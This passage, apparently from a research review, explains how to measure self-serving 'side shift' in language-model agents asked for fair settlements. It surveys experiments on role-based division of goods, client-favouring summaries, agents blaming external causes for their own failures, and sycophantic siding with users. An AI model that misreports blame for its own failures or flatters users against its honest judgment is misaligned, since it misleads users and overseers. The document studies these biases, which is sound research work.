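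An experimenter could measure a side shift in these negotiations by asking each agent privately for a fair price before the first offer. The experimenter can put the question in a copy of the agent's context and then discard the copy, so the answer can't affect the bargaining. The agents must also have the same facts. In TERMS-Bench, a seller knows only that it needs at least $49.60 and a buyer only that it can pay up to $82.60, so they could name different fair prices without bias. Both would have to see both limits, or neither, before giving their estimates.

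## What experiments have found when a model is given a stake or a side

No published study appears to have compared language models' fairness estimates under role-first and facts-first prompts. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses withholding biasing information from a model, but as a remedy for bias.

Other experiments have given models something to gain, a client to argue for or responsibility for a failure, and measured how their judgments changed. They can show whether a role affects a model's judgment, which it must do for the timing of the role to matter.

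### Dividing goods as one of the recipients

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* comes closest to measuring a side shift. Hosseini and Khanna asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B to divide goods fairly among three people, and each model answered every problem 100 times. The models could throw a good away but could not split it between people. Each person's values for the goods added up to 100.

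In one problem, the main conflict is over Good C, which is worth 40 to Person 2 and 45 to Person 3. If Person 2 gets it, along with another good worth 20, Person 2 ends up with 60 and Person 3 with 52. If Person 3 gets Good C instead, Person 2 ends up with 20 and Person 3 with 97. Answering as outsiders, GPT-4o and Claude most often gave Good C to Person 2, and Llama most often gave it to Person 3. Gemini gave it to Person 2 but discarded the good worth 20.

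The experimenters then told the models that they were one of the recipients. A difference between a model's answers as an outsider and as a recipient may not come from the role, because the prompts also differ in other ways. The experimenters asked the outsider for the fairest division. They asked the recipient for a fair division that the others would also accept, and said it would take effect only if everyone agreed. In a separate test, asking for a division "acceptable by all" instead of a fair one made all four models choose the division with the largest total value more often. In the Good C problem, that division gives Person 2 only 20 and Person 3 97. Llama chose it in 69 percent of its answers as an outsider and in 98 percent as a recipient, whether it was Person 2 or Person 3. Llama was probably just responding to the new wording, although the increase makes it look self-sacrificing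 as Person 2 and self-serving as Person 3.

Comparing the two recipient roles with each other largely avoids this problem, because both prompts are requests for an acceptable division. The table shows what each person's goods are worth in the model's most common answer. A self-serving model would give a person more when it plays that person.

| Model | Problem | Person 2's goods, model as Person 2 | Person 2's goods, model as Person 3 | Person 3's goods, model as Person 3 | Person 3's goods, model as Person 2 |
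|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | First | 48 | 45 | 25 | 20 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Good C | 40 | 20 | 97 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | First | 48 | 45 | 52 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | Good C | 20 | 60 | 54 | 97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | First | 48 | 48 | 23 | 43 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Good C | 40 | 40 | 54 | 54 |
| Llama 3 70B | First | 93 | 93 | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3 70B | Good C | 20 | 20 | 97 | 97 |

Gemini favoured itself in both problems and kept Good C in either role. GPT-4o slightly favoured itself in the first problem but gave Good C away in either role in the second. Llama's most common division never changed.

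Claude changed its answer only in the first problem. As Person 3, it kept a good worth 23 and threw away another that it valued at 20, rather than giving it to either of the other two people, who valued it at 3 and 2. This helped nobody, unlike a negative side shift in a lawsuit, which helps the other side.

These are the most common answers, but some came up in only a minority of runs. GPT-4o's answer as Person 2 in the first problem came up 20 times in 100, and its two answers in the Good C problem came up 35 and 32 times. A small change in its preferences could have made a different division the most common. Gemini's result in the Good C problem is firmer, because it gave the same answer in all 100 runs as Person 2, and in 59 runs as Person 3 it took both of the goods that Person 3 values most.

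Changing the role may also have changed the order of the people in the prompt. In the example that Hosseini and Khanna print, the model's own values come first. Order alone strongly affected some models. When Claude was an outsider, shuffling the people in the first problem reduced the frequency of its most common answer by 73 percentage points. The same shuffle in the Good C problem changed the frequency of Gemini's most common answer by only one point, so order is a less likely explanation for Gemini's self-serving result.

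People showed no significant bias in this task. In the original experiment, 28 percent of outsiders gave Person 2 both Good C and the good worth 20, and 34 percent of people playing Person 2 claimed the equivalent goods for themselves. Yet people are clearly biased in the motorcycle lawsuit. The task may explain the difference, since exact values and the absence of disputed testimony leave less room for a self-serving reading of the facts. A model that shows no shift in this task could still show one in a lawsuit.

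The division the models chose as fair also depended on how the experimenters asked the question. In the Good C problem, GPT-4o, as an outsider, proposed giving everyone exactly 45 in only one of 100 runs. When it chose from a list of options, it picked that division more than 80 percent of the time. An experimenter who asks for a settlement figure might therefore measure a different side shift than one who offers a choice of five settlements.

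All four models date from 2024. The experiment measures the combined effect of reading and answering in role. It also has no usable neutral baseline, because the outsider is given a different task.

### Choosing facts for a client

Babcock and Loewenstein thought that people become biased by weighing evidence selectively, and tested this in part by having the students rate 16 arguments. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) looked for selective use of evidence in summaries written by models. They gave OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half from criminal law and half from private law. For each criminal case, the models wrote one summary each as a judge, a prosecutor and a defence attorney, and one with no role. In private cases, attorneys for the plaintiff and the respondent replaced the prosecutor and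 defence attorney.

Other models then listed the facts and legal reasoning in each decision, labelled each item as favourable, unfavourable or neutral to the defendant (or, in private cases, the plaintiff), and checked which items each summary included. The score for a role is the percentage of favourable items included minus the percentage of unfavourable items included. The difference between the two sides' scores has the same structure as a side shift. The table shows these differences in percentage points, as scored by GPT-4o and by a DeepSeek model.

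| Comparison | Facts, GPT-4o | Facts, DeepSeek | Reasoning, GPT-4o | Reasoning, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence minus prosecution | 1.1 | 2.2 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Plaintiff's attorney minus respondent's | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.6 | −2.4 |

The differences in fact scores are all in the expected direction, but they are tiny. The scores for these roles had standard deviations of 1.3 to 4.7 points across the combinations of models that wrote and evaluated the summaries, so the differences could easily be noise.

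The larger differences in criminal reasoning may come from the instructions. The prosecutor's prompt required the model to consider both incriminating and exculpatory facts, as Swiss law does, while the defence attorney's prompt required it to present arguments supporting the client and refute likely counterarguments. The private-law comparison avoids this problem because the attorneys on both sides received the same instructions. There, the two scoring models gave conflicting results even on which side's attorney selected more pro-plaintiff reasoning.

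Cho and colleagues write that the models select content to suit their role "even when prompts include balancing instructions", but only the judge and the prosecutor received them. Testing whether such instructions restrain an advocate would require giving them to the defence attorney. Spamann ran a similar test with law students, and reminding them to be neutral had no detectable effect on the gap between the two sides.

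A neutral baseline can mislead when its task differs from the one given with a role. By GPT-4o's scoring, summaries written with no role favoured the defendant by 4.7 points in their choice of facts, compared with 1.2 points for the defence attorney's summaries and 0.1 for the prosecutor's. Measured against the no-role summaries, the defence role appears to make a model 3.5 points less favourable to the defendant. The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation. The no-role prompt asked only for a summary of the judgment, whereas the defence prompt asked for legal arguments first and then the facts that support them.

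Three annotators with Swiss legal training saw much more partisanship when they read summaries of ten cases, five of them criminal. They judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than 20 percent of its prosecution summaries. Two summaries can include nearly the same facts and still argue for opposite results, which the score based on included facts would miss. However, the defence prompt had asked for an argument, so the annotators' judgments mainly confirm that the model followed its instructions.

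A partisan summary also differs from a fairness estimate. A model could leave out damaging testimony because its client would want that, yet still name an impartial figure when asked for one. The omissions would matter more if the model later relied on its summary, as it might when it reasons before answering.

An experimenter could measure this effect by having a model summarise the motorcycle case once for each side, then giving each summary to a fresh copy assigned no side. If the copies call $38,000 fair after reading the plaintiff's summary and $30,000 after the defendant's, the choice and presentation of facts alone can produce an $8,000 difference. Cho and colleagues did not run this test. Both of their summarising models were released in December 2024 and were nearly two years old by October 2026.

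### Explaining failures and sharing credit

A model might also favour itself when it explains why something went wrong. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests this by telling a model that it succeeded or failed at a task and asking how far internal factors explain the result. A model counts as self-serving if it takes more responsibility for success than for failure. But an impartial judge might also explain a success and a failure differently, because they are different events.

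In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a role swap, which keeps the event the same, on 200 records of failed tasks. They were looking for a bias that psychologists have described in people, who tend to blame circumstances for their own failures and the person for someone else's. GPT-5.1 wrote the records and was told to leave the cause unclear. For example, a program might time out because of a slow server or a badly chosen setting. In half of the records an agent failed a human user, and in the other half one agent failed to carry out another agent's plan.

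Six models each judged every record twice, once as the agent reflecting on its own failure and once as an outside auditor. Only the system message differed. The models had to blame either the agent or external causes. GPT-5 blamed the agent in 94 of the 100 records involving a human user when it was cast as the auditor, and in 73 when it was cast as the agent. This 21-point difference is analogous to a side shift.

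We can also calculate this difference using only the records on which the two roles disagree, because the others cancel out. Let *V* be the number of records in which only the auditor blames the agent, and *R* the number in which only the agent blames itself. The difference is *V* − *R*, which for GPT-5 is 22 − 1 = 21. Li and colleagues emphasise *V* and the total *V* + *R*, but both would be high for a model that answered at random. Subtracting *R* from *V* removes the effect of random answers on average.

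All six models had a positive difference in both halves of the test, ranging from 4 to 26 points. With 100 records in each half, most of these differences have a margin of error of roughly 10 points. Only the 4-point difference, for GPT-5.1 on the records with a human user, could easily be due to chance.

Li and colleagues interpret that low figure as a sign that more capable models are less biased, though not free of bias, but the evidence is weak. GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in 94 of those 100 records in both roles, which left little room for a difference. On the records with two agents, where its judgments were more evenly divided, the difference was 20 points. GPT-5 also had a larger difference than the smaller GPT-5-mini on the records with a human user. GPT-5.1 may also have had an unusual advantage, since it was judging records it had written.

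The design controls the facts well, because the record is identical in both roles. But it has no neutral condition, so it can't separate leniency in the agent from harshness in the auditor. An auditor's job is to find faults, and the word "auditor" might itself make a model stricter. The role also comes in the system message, before the record, so the design can't separate the effect of reading the record in role from the effect of answering in role. Additional runs could test whether the timing of the role assignment affects blame by putting both the role and the record in user messages, with the role first in half of these runs and last in the other half.

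In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used failures with known causes. A model had to answer financial questions or write database queries from evidence that another program had retrieved. A failure was external if necessary evidence was missing, and the model's own if the evidence was sufficient but the answer was wrong. The prompts cast the judging model as either a defensive executor or a critical observer, wording that itself strongly encourages the bias. QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, blamed external causes as the executor and the model's own error as the observer in 14.7 percent of the financial cases and 24.2 percent of the database cases. GLM-4.6 changed its explanation between roles in 52.7 percent of the financial cases, but fewer than half of these changes followed that self-serving pattern.

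Li and colleagues also trained a small model to write out its role's first reaction, then an opposing view, then a conclusion based on the evidence, and rewarded it for identifying the right cause. After training, the model still shifted blame in the self-serving direction in 5.4 percent of the financial cases and 10.2 percent of the database cases. Without that reward, the rates were 16.8 and 27.2 percent. This suggests that developers can reduce the effect of a role when there is a correct answer to reward. A fairness estimate has no correct answer, so the same training would need to reward something else, such as giving the same figure from both sides.

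### When two agents share the outcome

Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, studied partners who win and lose together, unlike opponents in a lawsuit, but may still disagree about who deserves the credit. They paired 800 agents, all running Llama 3.3 70B, in a game about gathering food near a predator. Each agent chose one of nine numbered locations, with higher numbers offering more food but a greater risk of attack. The pair went to the midpoint of their choices and shared the outcome equally. Each agent then rated its own share of the credit for a successful trip, or of the blame for an attack, from 0 to 1 in five steps.

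On average, agents claimed 0.031 more credit than blame, compared with 0.081 for 764 people who played the same game. The agents' figure is smaller partly because they chose the midpoint of the scale, "half each", in 74 percent of trials and never chose the top value. An agent that chose the midpoint regardless of the outcome would show no bias on this measure.

The averages also don't show which partner was biased. Among people, it was mainly the more cautious partner, who claimed 0.469 of the credit but accepted only 0.300 of the blame. Cautious agents showed almost no bias, claiming 0.434 of the credit and accepting 0.430 of the blame. Riskier agents claimed 0.656 of the credit and accepted 0.568 of the blame. That gap of about 0.09 made them more self-serving than riskier people, whose gap was 0.02.

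Gallice's test applies here because the two partners' shares of the same outcome should add up to 1. When partners chose different locations, the agents' average claims added up to about 1.09 for credit and 1.00 for blame. The riskier agent claimed about 66 percent of the credit, while its partner thought the riskier agent deserved about 57 percent. Both thought the riskier agent deserved about 57 percent of the blame. The sums are approximate because the published figures are averages across agents.

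The disagreement over credit resembles a side shift of 9 percentage points, but the experimenters had also prompted some agents to be willing to take risks and others to be averse to them. An agent told to like risk may think risk-taking deserves more credit, even when judging someone else. A role swap would separate the two explanations by showing an agent the same trial from its partner's position without changing its personality.

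Okada and colleagues also tested whether these judgments were related to behaviour. People who gave more weight to their partner's preferences showed less bias in claiming credit. The relationship was weaker among agents, and could have been due to chance once the analysis accounted for how far apart the partners were. In the lawsuit experiments, the gap between the two sides' estimates predicted whether they settled. If models' judgments are less closely tied to their behaviour than people's are, a large side shift might have little effect on their bargaining. The evidence for a weaker link comes from one model, released in December 2024, in a game with no offers to reject.

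### Newer models and results by model

A model given someone's position does not always defend it. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, on posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The writers mark replies that succeed, and the study used 3,016 pairs of replies with one successful reply in each. In one condition, a model played the writer and judged whether a reply had changed its view. In the other, it predicted, as an observer, whether the reply had changed the writer's view.

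All eight models were easier to persuade when playing the writer than when observing, which is the opposite of what we would expect if holding a position biased a model toward it. However, the writers had asked to be challenged, and a model playing one of them may have adopted that openness along with the opinion. A litigant's agent would not have the same encouragement to concede.

The models also judged the replies differently from the real writers. When playing the writer, they scored from 0.079 (GPT-4o-mini) to 0.178 (GPT-5.5) on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Even a newer model may poorly predict how a person in the same position would respond.

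GPT-5.5 is the newest OpenAI model in any of these experiments, but the experiment that used it did not measure fairness or blame. In the role-swap experiment on blame, the newest was GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. The experiment on dividing goods used only models from 2024. Differences between models in the table below may also reflect differences in the tasks, and figures from one measure can't be converted into another.

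| Study | Model | What the result measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Value of a recipient's goods when the model plays that recipient, compared with when it plays another | Higher in both problems |
| *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* | GPT-4o | Same | Higher in one problem, lower in the other |
| *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Same | Lower for one recipient in one problem, otherwise equal |
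| *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* | Llama 3 70B | Same | Equal in both problems |
| Cho and colleagues | o1 and Llama 3.3 70B combined | Selection of facts favouring the plaintiff, plaintiff's attorney minus respondent's | 1.6 or 2.5 points, depending on the scoring model |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | How much more often the auditor blames the agent than the agent blames itself | 4 points with a human user, 20 with two agents |
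| Li and colleagues | GPT-5 | Same | 21 and 13 points |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | Same | 16 and 18 points |
| Li and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Same | 11 and 23 points |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Same | 25 and 26 points |
| Li and colleagues | QwQ-32B | Same | 15 and 21 points |
| Okada and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Credit claimed minus blame accepted, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.031 |
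| Chen and colleagues | Eight models, including GPT-5.5 | Resistance to persuasion when playing the writer, compared with observing | Lower in all eight |

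## Prompt features that can look like self-serving fairness

A prompt that assigns a side often does other things too. In their Swiss cases, Cho and colleagues asked the defence attorney for arguments but the prosecutor for balance. If a model would call $33,000 fair in the motorcycle case whichever side it was on, its side shift should be zero. But an instruction to win, a combative persona, a target price, a private fact or a client who is also the user could each raise the plaintiff's figure and lower the defendant's.

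### Instructions to win

Developers usually tell a negotiating agent to get the best deal for its client, and the agent may keep advocating when it is asked for a fair figure. If the motorcyclist's agent answers $45,000 and the driver's agent $22,000, the measured side shift is $23,000.

A case with nothing to dispute can expose agents that are still advocating when asked what is fair. Suppose a customer admits owing $10,000 on an invoice, and both sides have the signed contract. A biased reading of the evidence can't move the fair figure far from $10,000, because no evidence favours the customer. If the creditor's agent calls $13,000 fair and the customer's agent calls $6,000 fair, they are probably still advocating. Another sign of advocacy is an estimate that becomes more extreme when the instruction changes from "negotiate firmly" to "win at any cost", with the side and the facts unchanged.

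To control for this, the prompt names the party the agent represents but withholds the bargaining instructions until the model has given its estimate. Comparing this version with one that gives the instructions first also measures their effect. If the shift is $23,000 when the instructions come before the estimate and $6,000 when they come after, they account for $17,000 of it.

Debate is an extreme form of advocacy, and models that take part in it make private predictions that favor their own side. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models argued for or against policy motions. After writing each speech, a model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory. Even when models faced identical copies of themselves and were told that their opponent was equally capable, their opening bets averaged 64.1. On average, the debater for a motion rated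 that side's chance of winning about 28 points higher than its opponent did.

These bets resemble award predictions more than fairness estimates, and they may partly reflect the model's confidence in its own debating skill. They also can't show that arguing caused the gap, because every debater knew its side and had just written a speech for it. Asking some debaters to bet before they wrote anything would help separate the effect of arguing from the effect of knowing their side.

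### Personas

A prompt may also describe a character, such as "a feared plaintiff's lawyer who has never accepted a low offer". A model given that description is likely to give a high figure, whatever it would estimate without the description. If the defendant's prompt describes a suspicious insurance adjuster instead, the character changes along with the side, and the side shift includes the effects of both.

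An experimenter can test whether the personas themselves cause different estimates by giving each character a dispute in which it represents nobody. If the lawyer's estimate for a road accident between two strangers is $6,000 higher than the adjuster's, the characters differ for reasons unrelated to having a client. The simplest control is to drop the persona and tell the model only which party it represents. If the experiment needs a persona, both sides should get the same one, such as "an experienced lawyer".

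The check should cover several wordings, because a persona that makes no difference in one prompt may matter in another. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how 57 personal attributes changed the answers of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then reworded the prompts. In all six model pairs tested, patterns measured under the old wording predicted the new answers less well than freshly measured patterns did, even after the old patterns were rescaled.

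Some prompts also supply an opinion, as in "Your position is that the driver was careless." Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave models moral dilemmas, then attributed an answer the model had not preferred to the model itself or to someone else. GPT-4o came to favour that answer in 91 percent of trials when it was presented as GPT-4o's own earlier choice, 44 percent when it was presented as the user's, and 17 percent when it was presented as another AI's. Much of the effect depended on the word "your". In a smaller test, removing it cut GPT-4o's rate from 81 to 13 percent. Newer models were much less susceptible, and the wording made little difference to GPT-5.4. Still, a clean prompt should name the client without giving the model a position to defend.

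### Numbers that only one side sees

Negotiation prompts often give each side a target price or a reservation price (the worst price it will accept). Suppose the plaintiff's prompt mentions a target of $60,000 and the defendant's mentions $15,000. These numbers can pull a model's later estimates toward them, an effect called anchoring, even though they aren't evidence about the accident. If each extra dollar in the target raises the estimate by 20 cents, the $45,000 difference produces a side shift of $9,000 in a model that doesn't favour its side.

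Swapping the numbers, so that the plaintiff's agent gets the $15,000 figure and the defendant's agent gets the $60,000 one, tests whether anchoring or the assigned side caused the shift. The shift becomes −$9,000 if anchoring caused all of it and stays the same if the assigned side did. Showing neither agent a number, or showing both agents both numbers in the same order, controls for anchoring.

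Prices in simulated bargaining respond strongly to such numbers. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had four models bargain against copies of themselves over 161 items from Craigslist, a classified-ads site. The seller and buyer each had a target price, such as $15 and $13 for a stool. Telling the seller to open above its target raised the final price in all four models. On a scale from the buyer's target (0 percent) to the seller's (100 percent), the published averages imply that GPT-4o's final price rose from about 73 percent to about 99 percent. Warning the buyer about the tactic reduced the increase but didn't eliminate it.

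A high opening offer also puts pressure on the buyer, so these results don't isolate anchoring. The same is true of *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, in which the final price of a car followed the first price named far more closely than it followed how much either agent cared about price. Neither experiment included a private fairness estimate. However, *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models are more susceptible to anchors when they are less confident in their answers. An ambiguous case has no single fair settlement, so anchors may have a strong effect there.

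Asking a model to think harder is not a dependable control. Takenami and colleagues found that two reasoning models, o1 and QwQ, were less susceptible to the seller's anchor, but the reasoning models tested in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) were never less biased than the ordinary models from the same families. In that study, asking the model to restate the anchor before answering reduced anchoring on all five questions, but the reduction was not statistically significant, and anchoring increased in one model.

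Even a number meant to correct a bias can become an anchor. When Prasad and Nguyen told debaters that their chance of winning was exactly 50 percent, the average opening bet fell from 64.1 to 50.0. OpenAI's o3-mini bet exactly 50 all 12 times. The instruction may have corrected its tendency to bet too high, or the model may have copied the number.

### Facts that only one side has

Unlike an anchor, a private fact can justify a different estimate. Suppose only the plaintiff's file contains a doctor's letter predicting a second operation on the motorcyclist's knee. The plaintiff's agent should then name a higher figure than the defendant's agent, and so should an impartial reader of the plaintiff's file.

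An experimenter can measure this effect by giving each file to a model that has not been assigned a side. If its estimates average $38,000 on the plaintiff's file and $30,000 on the defendant's, the difference in information explains $8,000 of a $14,000 side shift. If the shift disappears once both agents have the letter, it was caused by the difference in information and not by self-serving judgment.

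Experimenters can control for differences in information as Babcock and colleagues did with their students, by giving both sides the same file and telling each that the other has it too. Telling them matters because an agent that expects its opponent to have hidden evidence might adjust its estimate.

A reservation price can be both an anchor and a relevant fact. If a seller won't accept less than $80 for a bicycle because she has just spent $80 repairing it, her limit is some evidence of a fair price. If she chose it because she needs $80 for rent, it is much less relevant. Experimenters can avoid having to decide how relevant the limit is by giving both agents the number and the reason for it.

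### Siding with the user

If the motorcyclist himself asks his agent what a fair settlement would be, the agent may favour him because he is the user, on top of any effect of representing him. This user-siding is a form of sycophancy, in which models tell users what they want to hear.

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor measured user-siding in models that had no client to represent. They assembled 60 disputes about matters such as loans, inheritances, child custody and overhanging trees, each with two accounts based on the same facts, one from each party's point of view. Every prompt contained both accounts in full, labelled "My side of the story" and "Their side of the story", and asked the model which side it would take. The model had to answer only "You" or "Them".

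Swapping the labels and the order of the accounts gave four versions of each dispute, or 240 prompts. Balancing the order was important because, in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed which party won in 11 to 58 percent of trials, depending on the judge model.

Christian and Mazor measured support in logits, the raw scores from which a model computes the probability of each possible next token. The difference between two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of the odds of one against the other. If *L* is the model's support for party A over party B, user-siding is

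*U* = *L*(when A is the user) − *L*(when B is the user).

This difference has the same form as a side shift. It averaged 16.10 logits for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and 9.34 for GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1 would be evenly split on a dispute without knowing who the user was, a difference of 9.34 centred on that point means that it sides with A about 99 percent of the time when A is the user and about 1 percent when B is. Qwen favoured the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of them.

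These figures may be too high. "You" always meant the user, so a model that produces the word "You" more readily than "Them" would get a positive score even if it had no preference between the parties. Swapping labels and order doesn't remove this problem, but asking for a dollar figure would. The scores also can't be converted into dollars, so they don't show how much user-siding would add to a side shift.

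Instructions did not make either model neutral. GPT-4.1 still sided with the user, though less strongly, when asked to ignore which party was the user or to answer as if it did not know. Asking it not to be sycophantic made it favour the other party, with a score of −5.94. Qwen's score stayed above 11 logits in the user's favour under every instruction.

Christian and Mazor then gave a blinded copy of each model the same two accounts, with labels such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side". They put the copy's verdict into the original model's context as the output of a software tool, then measured the original model's answer. This reduced siding with the user much more than instructions alone did, but did not eliminate it. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict 83 percent of the time when that verdict favoured the user and 76 percent when it did not. Qwen followed it 94 and 89 percent of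 the time, respectively.

The experimenters had to supply the verdict because the models rarely obtained a useful one themselves. Qwen almost never consulted a copy in these disputes, and GPT-4.1 often left out information that the copy needed. Christian and Mazor interpret the uneven deference as a sign that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. A model already leaning toward the user could also just be easier to convince with a verdict that agrees. Either way, the blinded copy can supply a neutral baseline.

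### Replies to users and independent evaluations

A model may criticise someone's conduct when asked to judge it as an outsider, but leave out the criticism when replying to that person. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, using 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They got an independent evaluation by asking seven models to judge "the narrator", and a user-facing reply by sending only the post, as if the user had written it.

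Models that found the writer at fault in an independent evaluation often did not say so in their reply to the user. The rate ranged from 27.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 46.3 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, and was 40.6 percent for GPT-5. Models much more rarely cleared the writer in the evaluation and then found them at fault in the reply. Claude never did this, but it had cleared the writer in only about 12 posts.

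These rates probably overstate how often models side with the user, because only the independent prompt asked for an evaluation. A model given only the post might have offered sympathy or advice because it wasn't asked to judge. Asking for a judgment in both conditions would solve this.

The models also dropped their criticism more often, by 12.9 percentage points on average, when the system prompt said that the user had been feeling lonely. The motorcyclist's prompt might similarly mention his pain and distress while the driver's prompt has no equivalent. Any sympathy this evokes would raise only the plaintiff's estimate, so it would not cancel out of the side shift. Both prompts should contain the same emotional details, preferably in the shared case file.

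### Separating the user from the client

A neutral user can question an agent that represents a party, to separate the agent's tendency to side with the user from the effect of its assigned side. The full experiment varies the client and the user independently. The table gives invented average estimates for the motorcycle case.

| Agent represents | User is the motorcyclist | User is neutral | User is the driver |
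|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcyclist | $41,000 | $36,000 | $32,000 |
| Nobody | $38,000 | $33,000 | $29,000 |
| Driver | $36,000 | $31,000 | $27,000 |

When each client questions its own agent, the motorcyclist's agent answers $41,000 and the driver's agent answers $27,000, a side shift of $14,000. With a neutral user, the shift is $5,000. The other $9,000 is user-siding, which also appears in the row where the agent represents nobody. When each agent answers the opposing party, the motorcyclist's agent says $32,000 and the driver's agent says $36,000, so the shift is −$4,000. A shift that changes sign when the user changes clearly indicates user-siding.

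In this example, the effects of client and user add together. In a real model they might not, for example if the model favours a user more strongly when that user is also its client. The shift with a neutral user would still measure the effect of the assigned side when no partisan user is present.

The neutral user should not express a view of the case. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025), when the prompt described a judge who disagreed with them, models often defended a different position from the one they had initially favoured. So a clerk collecting estimates from both sides is a better questioner than a mediator known to be tough on careless drivers.

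### A contaminated prompt and a clean one

The following prompt for the plaintiff's agent contains all five problems:

> You are a tough trial lawyer who never backs down. I am the motorcyclist, and I want you to get me as much money as possible. Our target is $60,000. My doctor expects me to need another operation, but the driver doesn't know that. Read the case file below. What would be a fair settlement?

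The defendant's version would have a different character, user, aim, target and set of private facts. A clean prompt replaces all of this with a single assignment:

> I am a clerk and work for neither party. You represent the motorcyclist in a dispute with a driver. Both sides have the case file below and no other information. What exact dollar amount would a neutral third party call a fair settlement? Neither side will see your answer.

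For the other side, the second sentence becomes "You represent the driver in a dispute with a motorcyclist." The experimenter still has to balance the labels and the order of the parties.

To find out which feature matters, an experimenter can add the five features to the clean prompt one at a time, which takes six prompts per side, including the clean one. This method misses effects that depend on a combination of features, such as a target price that has little effect until the model is also told to reach it. Testing every combination takes 32 prompts per side.

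The experimenter should choose the wordings before seeing any results, because trying many versions and publishing only the largest side shift could make an unbiased model look self-serving. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) shows how many versions one experiment can have. Its test of anchoring had 2,430, which combined nine models, three system prompts (a human-like persona, an incentive or neither), several ways of presenting the anchor and other options.

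### Whether a clean prompt removes the phenomenon

Deployed negotiators normally have a target, instructions to win, and a client who may also be the user. Someone might therefore object that a prompt without these features tests a situation such agents will never face.

This is correct for predicting what a deployed agent will do. A firm that wants to know whether its agent's private estimates are skewed should measure the side shift under the prompt it uses in deployment. If that shift is $14,000, the firm should expect estimates from the two sides to differ by about that much, whatever the cause.

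A researcher who wants to know whether a model becomes biased merely by learning its side needs a prompt that changes only the side. If the estimate shifts by $5,000 under that prompt, only that $5,000 is evidence of such bias. The distinction also matters to the firm, because different causes need different remedies. Asking for the estimate before giving the bargaining instructions can remove advocacy, and having a neutral user ask for it can remove user-siding, but neither would remove the remaining $5,000 shift.

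The clean prompt may remove too much, because it describes no stake in the outcome. Telling both agents that the motorcyclist keeps whatever the driver pays would add a stake without instructing them to win. Engel and Glöckner's interns were biased without such a stake, so both versions are worth running.

The comparison between role-first and facts-first prompts can still work when another prompt feature affects both orders equally. For example, if an instruction to win adds $9,000 to the side shift in both orders, the $9,000 cancels when the experimenter subtracts one shift from the other. The instruction has to stay in the same place while the role assignment moves. "Get the best result for the party you represent" can come just before the question in both prompts because it doesn't name a side. But a strong enough instruction might make the agent state its opening demand in either order,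 and the two shifts would then be equal even if reading the facts in role had biased the model.

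## Prompt features that can hide self-serving fairness

A measured side shift of zero may mean that a model judges the case the same way from both sides. The model may instead be repeating a memorized figure or suppressing a bias because the prompt looks like a test, or the experiment may have averaged the bias away.

### Recognition of the published case

A model that has memorised the judge's published award of $30,560 may give that figure as the fair award whichever side it is assigned. Its side shift would then be zero, even if it favoured its own side in every case it had not seen before.

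Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found a similar pattern with anchors. Bose gave gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, a number (the anchor) and then asked it to estimate a quantity. The anchor had no effect on the median answer to general-knowledge questions, but the model's answers followed it almost completely when the quantities were invented. Following the anchor may have been reasonable in the invented cases, since the model had nothing else to go on. Still, the general-knowledge result shows that an influence that is strong on other questions can have no effect when the model already knows the answer.

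A model might instead reproduce the known finding, naming a high figure as plaintiff because participants in this experiment usually do. This would inflate the side shift. Bose also repeated a famous conformity experiment in which people hear others give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. When the prompt described a routine group task, gpt-oss-120B never went along with the wrong answer. When the prompt named the experiment, it did so 83.3 percent of the time, sometimes after stating the right answer. Naming the experiment barely changed the responses of two Llama models. The name may have worked as an instruction to conform, and Bose has not yet tested whether a wrong name would have a different effect.

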